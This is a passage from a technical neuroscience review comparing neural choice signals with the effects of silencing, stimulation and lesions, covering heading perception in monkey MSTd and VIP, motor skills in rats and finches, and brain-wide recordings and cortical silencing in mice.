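where choice is +1 for right and −1 for left. From this they worked out how closely the neuron's firing followed the heading when the choice was the same, and how closely it followed the choice when the heading was the same. Firing in MSTd mostly followed the heading, and firing in VIP mostly followed the choice.

Many neurons also had conflicting heading and choice preferences. For example, a neuron might fire more for leftward headings but also more before rightward choices. If the neurons' influence on choices were purely feedforward, the two preferences should agree, but Zaidel and colleagues found no reliable relationship between them in seven of the eight combinations of area, cue and data set they examined. They conclude that at least some of the choice signals in both areas come from the decision or from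 other influences further along the pathway.

Choice probability can hide such conflicts. Suppose a hypothetical neuron has a baseline $k_0$ of 20 spikes a second, a $k_h$ of −0.5 per degree and a $k_c$ of 3. Its response to heading alone favours left. But the monkey nearly always chooses left at 4° left and right at 4° right, so the neuron fires at 20 + 2 − 3 = 19 spikes a second at 4° left and 20 − 2 + 3 = 21 at 4° right. An experimenter who plots its firing against heading will therefore record a preference for right. Because the neuron also fires more before rightward choices, its choice probability will be above 0.5. Measured against its true preference for leftward headings, the choice probability would be below 0.5. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the neuron's firing pushes choices towards its preferred heading.

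If VIP's choice signals are mostly feedback, silencing VIP should do little harm. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues object that simple feedback cannot make the signals as large as they are. Suppose a neuron receives a noisy copy of the animal's heading estimate. The noise weakens the neuron's heading tuning and its choice correlation equally, so the choice correlation equals $\vartheta/\vartheta_k$, the same value as for an optimal readout. In MSTd, choice correlations were 1.1 times this value on vestibular trials and 1.2 times on visual trials, and neither ratio was reliably different from 1. In VIP, they were 2.4 times this value on vestibular trials and 2.0 times on visual trials.

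This objection assumes that VIP receives a graded estimate. Suppose it receives the final decision instead, so that a neuron fires $\kappa$ more than average before one choice and $\kappa$ less before the other, with much larger noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The neuron's average response to headings near straight ahead then predicts a choice correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\kappa/\sigma$. Its choice probability is about $0.5 + \kappa/(\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$, which the usual conversion turns into a choice correlation of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\kappa/\sigma$. This is $\pi/2$, or about 1.6, times the predicted value. A ratio of 1.6 is below VIP's confidence interval for the vestibular trials (2.0 to 3.1) but within its interval for the visual trials (1.4 to 2.7). So feedback of the decision could explain more of VIP's choice signal than the objection allows.

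### Stimulating MSTd, MT and VIP

Gu and colleagues also stimulated 150 MSTd sites in two monkeys, with a current peaking at 20 microamperes. On visual trials, choices shifted towards the neurons' preferred heading at 110 sites. Across all sites, the shift averaged 0.9° in one monkey and 1.5° in the other. On vestibular trials, the average shift was less than 0.1°, even though silencing MSTd raised vestibular thresholds.

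The probable reason is how the neurons are arranged. Visual heading preferences at sites 100 micrometres apart were closely correlated (0.82), but vestibular preferences were only weakly correlated (0.29), so the current probably excited neurons with conflicting vestibular preferences. This would not easily explain a failure of VIP stimulation to affect visual judgements, because visual heading preferences are clustered there too (Shao, Deangelis and colleagues, 2018, *Clustering of heading selectivity and perception-related activity in the ventral intraparietal area*).

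Xuefei Yu and Yong Gu recorded and stimulated at the same sites in MST (which includes MSTd), MT and VIP while monkeys judged the direction of motion in optic flow. The Institute of Neuroscience's *New Insights into Decoding Mechanisms of Sensory Signals* (2018) describes how they separated stimulus and choice signals, much as Zaidel and colleagues had done. Some neurons had the same preferred direction for stimulus and choice, while others had opposite preferences. Stimulating the neurons with opposite preferences tests how the brain uses them, because it should push choices toward the motion they prefer if the brain reads them as evidence for that motion, and the other way if their choice signals reflect how the brain uses them.

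In MST and MT, stimulation pushed choices towards the neurons' preferred motion, even at sites where this conflicted with the choice signal. At those sites, a neuron's choice correlation would have given the wrong direction for its influence. In VIP, stimulation had no significant effect, although the choice signals there were strong.

The VIP result conflicts with an earlier one. Zhang and Britten (2011), in *Parietal area VIP causally influences heading perception during pursuit eye movements*, reported that stimulating VIP biased heading choices towards the preferences of neurons at the site. The effect was larger during smooth pursuit, when the monkeys' eyes followed a moving target. Pursuit adds motion to the image on the retina, which the brain has to separate from the motion caused by travel. VIP also has signals related to eye movements and may help with this. The monkeys in the silencing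 experiments kept their eyes on a spot that moved with them, so those experiments would have missed a role that VIP has mainly during pursuit.

Training and screen layout may also matter. When Britten and van Wezel stimulated MST around the turn of the century, they too saw predictable effects mainly during pursuit, whereas Gu and colleagues saw them clearly without it. Gu and colleagues point out that Britten and van Wezel trained their monkeys only to report the point from which the flow expanded, and centred the range of headings on the neurons' receptive fields. Gu and colleagues' monkeys first learned the task with real movement, so they probably learned to interpret the flow as their own movement. A similar difference in training could contribute to the disagreement over VIP. Zhang and Britten's result is still evidence that VIP can influence heading judgements, and the Institute of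 Neuroscience team limits its conclusion about VIP to "the current experimental context".

### Two opposite readouts

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues asked how the brain could produce larger choice correlations in VIP but a larger effect from silencing MSTd. In their two-area model, the weights $a_M$ for MSTd and $a_V$ for VIP sum to 1, and silencing one area gives the other all the weight. Two very different sets of weights fitted the data, depending on what they assumed about noise.

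In the first version, each area holds far more information than the monkey uses, and the brain reads only the noisiest pattern of activity in each. The two areas have independent noise. On vestibular trials, the MSTd estimate has a variance of 15 square degrees and the VIP estimate 45. The most precise average would give MSTd about three times VIP's weight, but the choice correlations imply that MSTd gets only 0.8 times VIP's weight ($a_M = 0.44$, $a_V = 0.56$). The average therefore has a variance of about 17. Silencing VIP leaves only the MSTd estimate, with its variance of 15, so the threshold barely changes, much as in the earlier example of averaging two areas.

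The second version assumes information-limiting noise, which the two areas partly share. The MSTd estimate has a variance of 5, the VIP estimate has a variance of 38, and their covariance is 10. If the brain ignored VIP completely, MSTd's choice correlations would equal the values predicted for an optimal readout, and VIP's would be $10/5 = 2$ times the predicted values, not far from the measured 2.4. In this version, VIP predicts the choice so well because it shares noise with MSTd. The fitted weight on VIP was about one fourteenth of the weight on MSTd, so silencing VIP removes almost nothing from the readout.

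Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe this as giving VIP too little weight, since the best ratio would be about 9 to 1. But both ratios are uncertain (14 ± 7 observed, 9 ± 4 best), and they ignore the sign of the weights. With the variances above, the best readout would subtract a little of the VIP estimate to cancel the shared noise, as in the example of the two correlated neurons. This would lower the threshold only from about 2.2° to 2.0°.

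Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues consider the second version much more likely, because in the first the brain would waste more than 99% of the information in a population of just 1,000 neurons. If monkeys wasted that much information, they should keep improving with practice, but thresholds in such tasks usually level off within weeks. This argument is less secure than it was in 2018, because recordings by Moosavi and colleagues showed no ceiling on information in mouse visual cortex. Another weakness of the first version is that it matches the silencing results only if the two areas share almost no noise. If their noise is even weakly correlated, this version predicts that monkeys should get better at the task when VIP is silent.

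Both versions overestimate the importance of MSTd on vestibular trials. With the variances above, losing MSTd completely would raise the threshold by about 60% in the first version and nearly triple it in the second, but Gu and colleagues saw a rise of at most 19%. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate, and suggest that the drug silenced only part of MSTd or that a third area contributes. The second suggestion agrees with Gu and colleagues' simulation. If a third area contributes, the two-area model's weights for MSTd and VIP can only be approximate.

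### How to tell the readouts apart

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed two experiments that do not require recording from hundreds of neurons at once. One is to silence VIP by degrees, by varying the number of injections or the concentration of muscimol. If the brain gives VIP too much weight, silencing part of it should improve the monkey's performance. Based on the figures above, the threshold would fall by about 18% when VIP had lost roughly 70% of its influence, then return close to its original level as the rest of VIP was silenced. The other is to record from MSTd while VIP is silenced.

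| | VIP has too much weight | VIP has too little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on MSTd relative to VIP | 0.8 | 14 |
| Noise shared by the two areas | Almost none | Substantial |
| Threshold as more of VIP falls silent | Falls, then rises again | Stays about the same |
| MSTd choice correlations with VIP silent | 2.2 times as large | About the same (0.9 times) |

Recording from VIP while silencing MSTd would be less useful, because both versions predict that choice correlations in VIP would become about 1.3 times as large.

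Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues left both experiments for future work. Two years later, *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* still said VIP's causal role was not fully resolved. Yu and Gu's stimulation experiments, published four days before the model, are relevant but did not test either prediction directly. If VIP supplied more than half of the estimate, exciting a cluster of VIP neurons with similar preferences should have biased choices noticeably. It did not, which is easier to reconcile with a very small weight, at least for optic flow in the conditions Yu and Gu used.

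The brain's reliance on these areas may also depend on how much time the animal has. In *Dynamics of visual, vestibular, and decision signals in multisensory cortical areas*, Chiang, Haile and Fetsch (2026) recorded from MSTd and VPS while monkeys reported their heading as soon as they were ready. Within the time the monkeys took to decide, individual neurons had average thresholds of 55° to 90°, about 18 times those of the monkeys. Choice signals appeared only in the last few hundred milliseconds before the eye movement. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the evidence for quick decisions comes from elsewhere in the brain, or that the brain uses a small subset of these neurons or their activity in a brief window just before the choice. The 2012 deficits came from trials on which the monkeys had to wait two seconds before answering, so silencing MSTd in this version of the task would help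 distinguish these possibilities.

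## Brief silencing, permanent lesions and recovery

Much of the argument over LIP and VIP depends on how behaviour changed when experimenters silenced them. But silencing an area can be a misleading test of how much an animal normally uses it. Other circuits may compensate for the missing neurons so quickly that no deficit appears. The sudden loss may also disrupt other circuits, so that the animal fails at a task in which the silenced area normally plays little part.

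### Compensation within a single trial

Monkeys almost certainly use MT to judge motion, so a failure to find an effect of silencing it would probably be misleading. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence*, Fetsch and others gave MT neurons in two monkeys a light-driven pump, then silenced small groups of them with a weak red laser. The light reached neurons within 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres of the fibre tip, a group small enough to share a preferred direction. The laser came on with the moving dots on a random half of trials, and the dots lasted 95 to 925 milliseconds.

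Silencing these neurons should push choices away from the neurons' preferred direction, the reverse of what microstimulation does. Silencing did shift choices this way, but only weakly. When the laser cut local firing by more than 45%, choices shifted by the equivalent of 2.1% coherence. Most sessions showed no reliable effect when the researchers analysed each session as a whole.

This was partly because the effect faded. In the ten sessions with at least 800 trials, the shift was 3.5% coherence in the first 500 trials and 0.7% after that, although the laser suppressed the neurons at least as strongly late in the session as early. The bias also faded after LIP inactivation, but here the monkeys cannot have cancelled the effect just by demanding less evidence for the neglected answer, because laser and normal trials were mixed at random. That adjustment would have shifted choices on both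 kinds of trial and left the difference between them unchanged. The monkeys also had little reason to adjust, since they earned about 4% more reward on laser trials.

The effect also depended on how long the dots lasted. Within the first 500 trials of a session, the shift was 4.7% coherence for brief dots. When the dots and laser lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds, the shift was 0.6%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on confidence followed the same pattern. The laser suppressed the early activity equally in both cases, and the monkey could not know in advance when the dots would stop.

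This is hard to explain. Suppose the brain weighs every moment equally and stops relying on the suppressed neurons after 350 milliseconds. The evidence from before that point would still be biased, so a 700-millisecond trial should keep half of the shift, about 2.4% coherence. To remove all of it, the brain would also have to correct or discount evidence it had already gathered. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later areas sense the suppressed activity as abnormal and consult other sources, either elsewhere in MT or in other visual areas, though they call this speculative. (Language models can show a comparable self-repair when researchers ablate one of their components.)

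The finding of fast compensation needs to be replicated, because the researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data and the effect of duration was only marginally reliable for choices, though stronger for confidence. They found neither kind of fading in their earlier microstimulation data from one of the monkeys, so the brain may cope better with missing activity than with added activity. Muscimol in MT or MSTd clearly impairs judgements of stimuli that last one or two seconds, which suggests that fast compensation works only when enough neighbouring neurons remain active. If the result holds, an experimenter who silenced a small patch and used only long stimuli could wrongly conclude that the monkey does not use that patch.

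### A skill that survives a lesion but not brief silencing

Silencing can also produce too large an effect, as experiments on rats showed. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky had assumed, like nearly everyone in the field, that learned movements originate in the motor cortex. To test this, Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart (*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, 2015). Each rat gradually developed its own odd but highly repeatable series of movements that filled the interval.

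The researchers then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain. On their first day back, the rats made the same movements as before. According to Ölveczky's slides, *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* (2015), the lesions had a significant effect in only one of 11 rats. Another 11 rats whose motor cortex was destroyed before any training never mastered the task, whereas 15 intact rats did. Rats therefore seem to need motor cortex to learn this skill but not to perform it.

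Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, briefly silenced motor cortex in five rats that had learned the task. They injected a tenth of a microlitre of muscimol on the side that controls the preferred paw, affecting far less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The rats' performance dropped sharply and their practised movements broke down. Even the rat given the weakest muscimol solution was badly impaired. The team later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, and ten days after surgery it performed as well as before.

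Exciting motor cortex with light had a similar effect in five other rats. A pulse as short as 50 milliseconds, triggered by the first lever press, disrupted the rest of the sequence, even though the same light produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

### How the loss of an input upsets other circuits

The rat's motor circuits are too poorly mapped to trace how this happens, so Otchy and colleagues studied the zebra finch, whose song circuits are much better understood. An area called HVC generates the timing of the song and receives excitatory input from another area, Nif. After the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds first sang two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol, birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of a young bird or the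 song of an adult without HVC. Injecting the same dose closer to HVC did not disrupt the song, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

The researchers recorded in HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's resting activity dropped at once and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and HVC's pattern of activity during singing was returning to its old form. Most of the recovery in the pattern's timing happened overnight.

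Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons sets off the next. A neuron fires if

$$c + u > \theta$$

where $c$ is the input from the previous link, $u$ is the input from Nif and $\theta$ is the neuron's threshold. As a hypothetical example, let $c$ be 8, $u$ be 3 and $\theta$ be 10. The neuron fires while Nif is active, but falls silent without it. The order of the song is stored in the connections along the chain, and Nif only helps each link over its threshold. Even a slight loss of reliability matters in a long chain. If each of 40 links works 99.9% of the time, the chain runs to the end on 96% of attempts, but at 98% per link it does so on only 45%.

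Neurons tend to adjust their own excitability when their activity stays unusually low, a process called homeostatic regulation. Lowering $\theta$ to 7 in the example would make the neuron fire again without Nif. The neuron would not have to learn anything about the song, so the bird would not need to practise. In the model, songs first slowed and often stopped early, then recovered. The birds' songs changed in the same way, but the researchers could not exclude other mechanisms.

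They call such an area permissive, meaning that other circuits need its activity to work normally but do not get essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the animal cannot get elsewhere. Brief silencing of either kind of area can impair behaviour. This somewhat weakens the conclusions from muscimol in MSTd, since disrupted circuits further along could have caused part of the deficit in heading judgements. It is less of a concern in MT, because performance returned to normal when Katz and colleagues moved the stimulus out of the silenced part of the visual field. A general disturbance of the decision circuits should have impaired performance at both locations.

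Disturbing an input can also leave behaviour unchanged. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers used 200 milliseconds of light during song to perturb the Nif fibres that end in HVC. The light changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but the songs of the four birds tested stayed the same. Muscimol silences Nif itself and acts for much longer, so the size and duration of the loss probably matter.

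The end of silencing can also confound results. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015) reports that when the light silencing motor cortex was turned off, trained, hungry animals reached for food normally, even with no cue and no food present. An experimenter who measured behavior only after silencing ended could mistake this rebound for an effect of the silencing itself.

### Touch without barrel cortex

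The barrel cortex is the part of the sensory cortex that receives signals from a rodent's whiskers. In *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to hold down a lever and release it when a single whisker touched a pole. When the researchers silenced the barrel cortex with light, blocking about 95% of the spikes in its excitatory neurons, the mice did worse but still better than chance. The mice moved the whisker less vigorously, so it touched the pole less often and with less force, and they needed a stronger touch before they responded.

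The researchers then removed the barrel cortex that served the whisker in 11 mice. One day later, the mice were impaired in much the same way, but by the next session they had recovered completely. Accuracy jumped between the two sessions rather than climbing gradually within the first, as it might have if the mice were relearning the task. Their whisker movements also returned to normal, and they did not touch the pole harder or more often than before surgery to compensate for lost sensation. When the researchers trimmed the whisker, performance dropped to chance, so the mice had not switched to another sense.

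Some exposure to the task seems to have triggered the recovery, since time alone did not bring it about. Eight more mice rested for three days after surgery, many times longer than resting activity in the finches' HVC took to recover, but were still impaired when they returned to the task. They improved over later sessions, but more slowly than the mice that had rested for one day.

Mice that lost barrel cortex before training learned at about the same rate as intact mice, and a similar share failed to learn (5 of 14, compared with 6 of 17). Kawai and colleagues' rats, by contrast, could not learn without motor cortex. Hong and colleagues consider two explanations: barrel cortex and other structures may both be able to detect the touch, or losing barrel cortex may temporarily disrupt the structures that mainly detect it.

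Their conclusion applies to detecting an object and may not extend to harder uses of touch. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* (2025) found that mice judging the width of an opening with their whiskers needed an intact barrel cortex to perform and learn normally. By contrast, *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* (2021) found that barrel cortex lesions barely affected mice's ability to use their whiskers to step over obstacles in the dark, even on the first day after surgery.

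### Whether the animal relearned

An animal that recovers from a lesion may never have needed the lost area, or it may have learned to manage without it. In the first case, another area may already have been able to do the same job (redundancy), or the lost area may have been permissive, meaning that its sudden absence disrupted the circuits that perform the task.

Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, review the assumptions behind experiments of this kind and warn that results are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. No single manipulation separates the three explanations, but together they predict different patterns:

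| Observation | Temporary disruption | Redundancy | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief silencing | Impairs behaviour | Has little effect if the other area takes over at once | Impairs behaviour |
| First test after a rest without practice | Normal, if the rest is long enough | Normal | Impaired |
| Form of the recovered behaviour | The same as before | Much the same | Likely to differ in detail |
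| Removing a second area as well | Lasting deficit if the second area does the work, even when removed alone | Lasting deficit only when both are gone | Deficit returns if the second area had taken over |

Motor cortex in the lever-pressing rats fits the first column best. Briefly silencing it impaired performance, but rats with permanent lesions performed normally, and in their own idiosyncratic style, after days of rest without practice. They probably didn't relearn the task from scratch, because rats that lost motor cortex before training could not learn it at all. *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014), a doctoral thesis, adds a complication by reporting that lesioned rats that already knew the task could still learn to adjust its timing. Practice could therefore have improved their performance, but it doesn't explain how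 they performed well before they had any.

The finch results are also consistent with temporary disruption. Hong and colleagues point out that some attempts at singing may have been necessary for recovery. The birds with lesions on both sides are evidence against this, since their songs were already close to normal on the first day they sang.

Hong and colleagues' own mice are harder to classify. They failed the test after three days of rest, as we would expect if they had to relearn, but the mice that returned after one day then recovered too abruptly for ordinary relearning. Disrupted circuits in these mice may have needed to be used in the task before they could readjust. Damage to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to control movement, prevented recovery in mice that had also lost barrel cortex. This shows that the striatum matters, but not whether it took over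 after the cortex was lost or was mainly responsible for performing the task from the start. To find out, an experimenter would have to damage the striatum alone.

*Methods matter* (2018) describes this fuller comparison for eye movements. Permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs saccades only briefly, whereas losing both causes lasting deficits. Redundancy would explain why the lasting deficits appear only when both are lost. Simple redundancy would not predict the brief deficits, though, so the remaining structure must need time to take over or settle down.

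The speed of recovery is a weaker guide. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then returned almost to its original form, though some features of HVC's activity remained abnormal. So a slow recovery can restore the old behaviour without fully restoring the circuit's normal activity.

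The clearest lesion result shows that rats can perform the skill without motor cortex, but intact rats might still use it. Otchy and colleagues argue that motor cortex does not normally influence this skill. The unchanged movements support this view, because removing a real contribution would probably have altered some detail. *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* also supports it. In that study, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced specific pathways instead of whole areas. Rats needed the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum to learn a skill, but silencing these neurons after learning had no effect on performance. Silencing the neurons that reach the striatum from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, disrupted the learned movements and prevented the rats from relearning them.

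### When rats do need motor cortex

Other skills do depend on motor cortex. Kawai's thesis reports that lesions impaired rats trained to make precise movements with a joystick. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* found that silencing motor cortex stopped animals from starting or completing a reach for a food pellet. Its discussion suggests that this result may differ from Kawai and colleagues' because reaching for a pellet requires the animal to learn an exact position in space, while the lever task requires it to learn only a time interval. The one rat impaired by lesions in Kawai and colleagues' experiment had used unusually precise movements to reach the lever. The two experiments also differed in how suddenly they removed motor cortex activity, so off-target effects could account for some of the deficit in reaching.

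In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) kept the movements similar and varied what determined their order. Rats pressed three levers in a set sequence. Six practised one sequence until it was automatic. When the researchers destroyed these rats' motor cortex, performance dipped for a few days, and then all but one returned to their earlier level. Seven others followed lights that indicated which lever to press next, or repeated from memory a sequence they had just been shown. After the same lesion, their success rate fell to about chance, one in 12, and was still well below its old level a month later. They could still press individual levers without difficulty, so they had lost the ability to put the presses in the right order.

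Those seven rats had also practised a single fixed sequence in separate sessions. Before surgery, they performed it as accurately and quickly as the six rats that had learned nothing else. After surgery, the seven rats could no longer perform it reliably, and further training did not restore their performance. The two groups had behaved alike on the same task but depended on motor cortex to very different degrees because of what else they had learned.

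Mizes and colleagues explain this with a simple network model. If press A always leads to press B, circuits below the cortex can learn to produce B from the movement before it. If A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, the circuits also need information about the lights, which in the model reaches them through motor cortex. Learning both tasks keeps the link between A and B ambiguous, so these circuits never learn to produce the fixed sequence on their own.

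The model may also explain an apparent contradiction with Kawai's thesis, in which rats trained with external cues to produce the two timed presses kept the skill after a lesion. Those rats did not have to press levers in a different order on different trials, so the lower circuits could learn the whole pattern. The rat results also make it more plausible that differences in training explain some of the conflicting findings on LIP and VIP.

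## Choice signals across the rodent brain and the effects of silencing

Most of the experiments so far dealt with one or two areas that researchers chose because earlier work pointed to them. Because mouse brains are small, researchers can now record from most of the brain, or silence dozens of sites in turn, during a single task. Comparing the recordings with the effects of silencing shows how often an area that carries a choice signal is also one the mouse needs for the task.

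### A brain-wide map of choice

The largest recording comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes (thin electrodes with hundreds of recording sites) in 139 mice. The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which were mixtures of several neurons. Of these units, 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated single neuron. The recordings covered 279 brain areas, and the main analyses used the 201 with enough neurons.

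A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. The contrast ranged from 100% to 0%, where the patch was invisible. Within each block of 20 to 100 trials, the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that remembered recent trials could do better than chance even when it saw nothing. The mice chose correctly on 58.7% of trials with an invisible patch and 81.4% of all trials.

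For each area, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the direction of the turn from spike counts in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel first moved. Because recordings drift, a decoder can score above 50% using a neuron that has nothing to do with the choice. For example, a probe might slip so that the neuron seems to fire less as the session goes on, while the mouse happens to turn right more often towards the end. The researchers therefore measured how well a decoder scored when the neural activity had no real relation to what it was decoding. For the side of the patch, they typically generated 200 artificial trial sequences by the rules of the task and tried to decode those from the same neural activity. They built a separate baseline for choice.

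Choice was decodable in many areas, most strongly in parts of the hindbrain, midbrain, thalamus, hypothalamus and cerebellum. But a decoder can also succeed by detecting the patch or the block, because both correlate with choice. A stricter test compared each neuron's firing only between trials with the same stimulus and block but different choices. About 4% of neurons passed. In a similar test for the side of the patch, covering the first 100 milliseconds after it appeared, 0.5% passed.

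An earlier survey by Steinmetz and others (2019) found choice signals in fewer places. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) summarises the survey's results. Neurons in nearly every structure changed their firing before the mouse moved, but neurons that predicted which way it would move were rare and confined to regions such as the basal ganglia, midbrain and frontal cortex. The newer map adds the hindbrain and cerebellum.

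Meshulam and colleagues write that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. Recordings alone can't establish this because, as they acknowledge, some of the activity may be a copy of the motor command, sent from wherever the brain made the decision.

### Movements that give the choice away

Stopping the analysis at the first wheel movement excludes activity caused by the turn, but a mouse can move other parts of its body earlier. In most areas, more than half of the neurons Meshulam and colleagues recorded were correlated with movements of the nose, paws, pupil or tongue. If a mouse habitually shifts its jaw before choosing left, a neuron whose activity is correlated only with jaw movement will predict the choice.

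Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, measured how well such habits predict a mouse's choice. They analysed recordings of more than 50,000 neurons from 28 mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, then licked to the left or right. A decoder tried to predict the choice from video of the face and paws alone. Its score was on the same scale as choice probability, but was calculated without holding the tone fixed. The score was at chance (0.51) before the tone, averaged 0.66 from midway through the tone to the end of the wait, and reached 0.99 once the mice were licking. Nobody had trained the mice to make these early movements, and they varied from mouse to mouse. They could also vary from day to day, as in one mouse that kept still before licking left on one day but swung its paw before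 licking left on the next.

To separate movement from choice, Wang and colleagues looked for trials on which the mouse moved as it usually did before licking one way, but then licked the other way. A neuron that follows the choice should fire the same on these trials as on ordinary trials with the same choice, while a neuron that follows the movement should not. In a frontal area that mice need for directional licking, choice-related neurons outnumbered movement-related ones by 4.8 to 1. The ratio was 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain but only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, the part of the brainstem that controls the mouth and face.

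Unplanned movements therefore do not fully account for the choice signals in frontal cortex. But the cameras may have missed changes in posture. The comparison also used only correct trials, on which the choice always matched the tone, so a neuron that encoded only a memory of the tone would have counted as choice-related.

Removing all movement signals from the data could also be a mistake. Mice performed slightly better in sessions where their early movements were more predictive (correlation 0.33), so some may have used their posture to remember the answer during the wait. For those mice, the movement would be part of how they made the decision.

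### Coding and silencing in the same task

Zatka-Haas and colleagues mapped both coding and the effects of silencing. Their mice turned a wheel towards the side with the higher contrast, or held it still if both sides were blank. The option of not moving separated the decision to act from the decision about which way to turn. The researchers filmed activity across the upper surface of the cortex using a fluorescent protein, and compared the film with Steinmetz's recordings of 5,898 cortical neurons.

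They also used a laser to silence one of 52 cortical sites at a time, from when the stimulus appeared until the mouse responded. The laser's spread prevented them from telling the visual areas apart. The table shows the share of neurons related to each variable, with a dash where the researchers found none above chance.

| Cortical area | Stimulus | Whether to move | Which way | Effect of silencing |
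|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 25.2% | 2.8% | – | Choices shift 35% away from the opposite side |
| Secondary motor (frontal) | 5.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% | Choices shift 22% away from the opposite side |
| Primary motor | – | 15.3% | 1.8% | Wheel turns about 21% slower; choices unchanged |
| Primary touch | – | 20.1% | 3.0% | No clear change |

Across the sites, silencing shifted choices in proportion to how well local activity revealed the stimulus on the opposite side. Signals about whether to move did not predict the effect of silencing. Primary motor and touch cortex had the strongest such signals, yet silencing them did not make mice move less often, even at nearly three times the usual laser power.

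The timing of these effects supported the same conclusion. Brief laser pulses impaired performance if they hit visual cortex up to 130 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, or frontal cortex between 52 and 174 milliseconds after it. The end of each window matched the time when that area's activity best indicated the stimulus. The mice did not respond until about 273 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

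Zatka-Haas and colleagues then tried to predict the effects of silencing from the recordings. In their model, the evidence for a left choice is

$$Z_L = \alpha_L + v_cV_R + v_iV_L + m_cM_R + m_iM_L$$

where $V$ and $M$ are activity in visual and frontal cortex, the subscripts $L$ and $R$ give the hemisphere, and $c$ and $i$ mark the weights for the opposite and the same side. The evidence for a right choice, $Z_R$, is the mirror image. The odds of choosing left rather than not moving are $e^{Z_L}$, and likewise for right.

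In the fit to trials without the laser, $v_i$ was negative and $m_i$ was positive. Activity on one side of visual cortex therefore favoured one choice and opposed the other, while activity on one side of frontal cortex favoured both choices, though unequally.

Because of this difference, the model predicts different errors when each area is silenced. Take a hypothetical trial with a stimulus on the left, $Z_L = 1$ and $Z_R = -1$. The mouse correctly chooses left 67% of the time, wrongly chooses right 9% of the time, and stays still 24% of the time. If the right visual cortex was adding 2 to $Z_L$ and subtracting 1 from $Z_R$, silencing it raises wrong choices to 42%. If the right frontal cortex was instead adding 2 to $Z_L$ and 1 to $Z_R$, silencing it leaves wrong choices at 9%, but the mouse stays still 67% of the time. When the researchers silenced each area in a further experiment, the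 mice's errors resembled the model's predictions.

This is a rare case in which readout weights estimated from recordings predicted the effects of a perturbation. It probably worked in part because the experimenters varied the contrast on the two sides independently, so the model did not have to rely on small fluctuations that neurons share. The silencing map also helped somewhat, because the researchers already knew from it that silencing areas outside visual and frontal cortex did not affect choices, and they left those areas out of the model.

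The mice may still need the widespread movement signal. The laser silenced only one site in one hemisphere at a time, and Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining cortex could have compensated, or that the signal may be spread too widely for a local loss to matter.

### Harder tasks need more of the cortex

Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions*, silenced matching sites in both hemispheres of mice that ran along a virtual corridor and turned left or right at the end. In the easiest task, a tall visual guide marked the correct side throughout. In a memory task, the guide disappeared for the last metre. In the hardest task, small towers appeared briefly on both sides over about four seconds, and two seconds later the mouse had to turn towards the side with more towers.

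| Task | Correct without silencing | Sites where silencing impaired performance |
|---|---|---|
| Visible guide | 92.7% | Visual cortex and, less strongly, medial premotor cortex |
| Remembered guide | 73.2% | All 29 pairs |
| Counting towers | 69.3% | All 29 pairs |

Activity alone would not have predicted this difference. Imaging showed that activity ramped up across the cortex as the mice approached the reward, both when they counted towers and when they followed the visible guide.

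To compare tasks, Pinto and colleagues rescaled performance so that 0 meant chance and 100 meant normal. On this scale, silencing impaired performance more in harder tasks. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect, because the same percentage reduction in the log-odds of a correct answer lowers the rescaled score more in a harder task. If silencing cut the log-odds by 30% in every task, accuracy would fall from 92.7% to 85.6% with the visible guide, a rescaled score of 83, and from 69.3% to 63.9% in the towers task, a rescaled score of 72.

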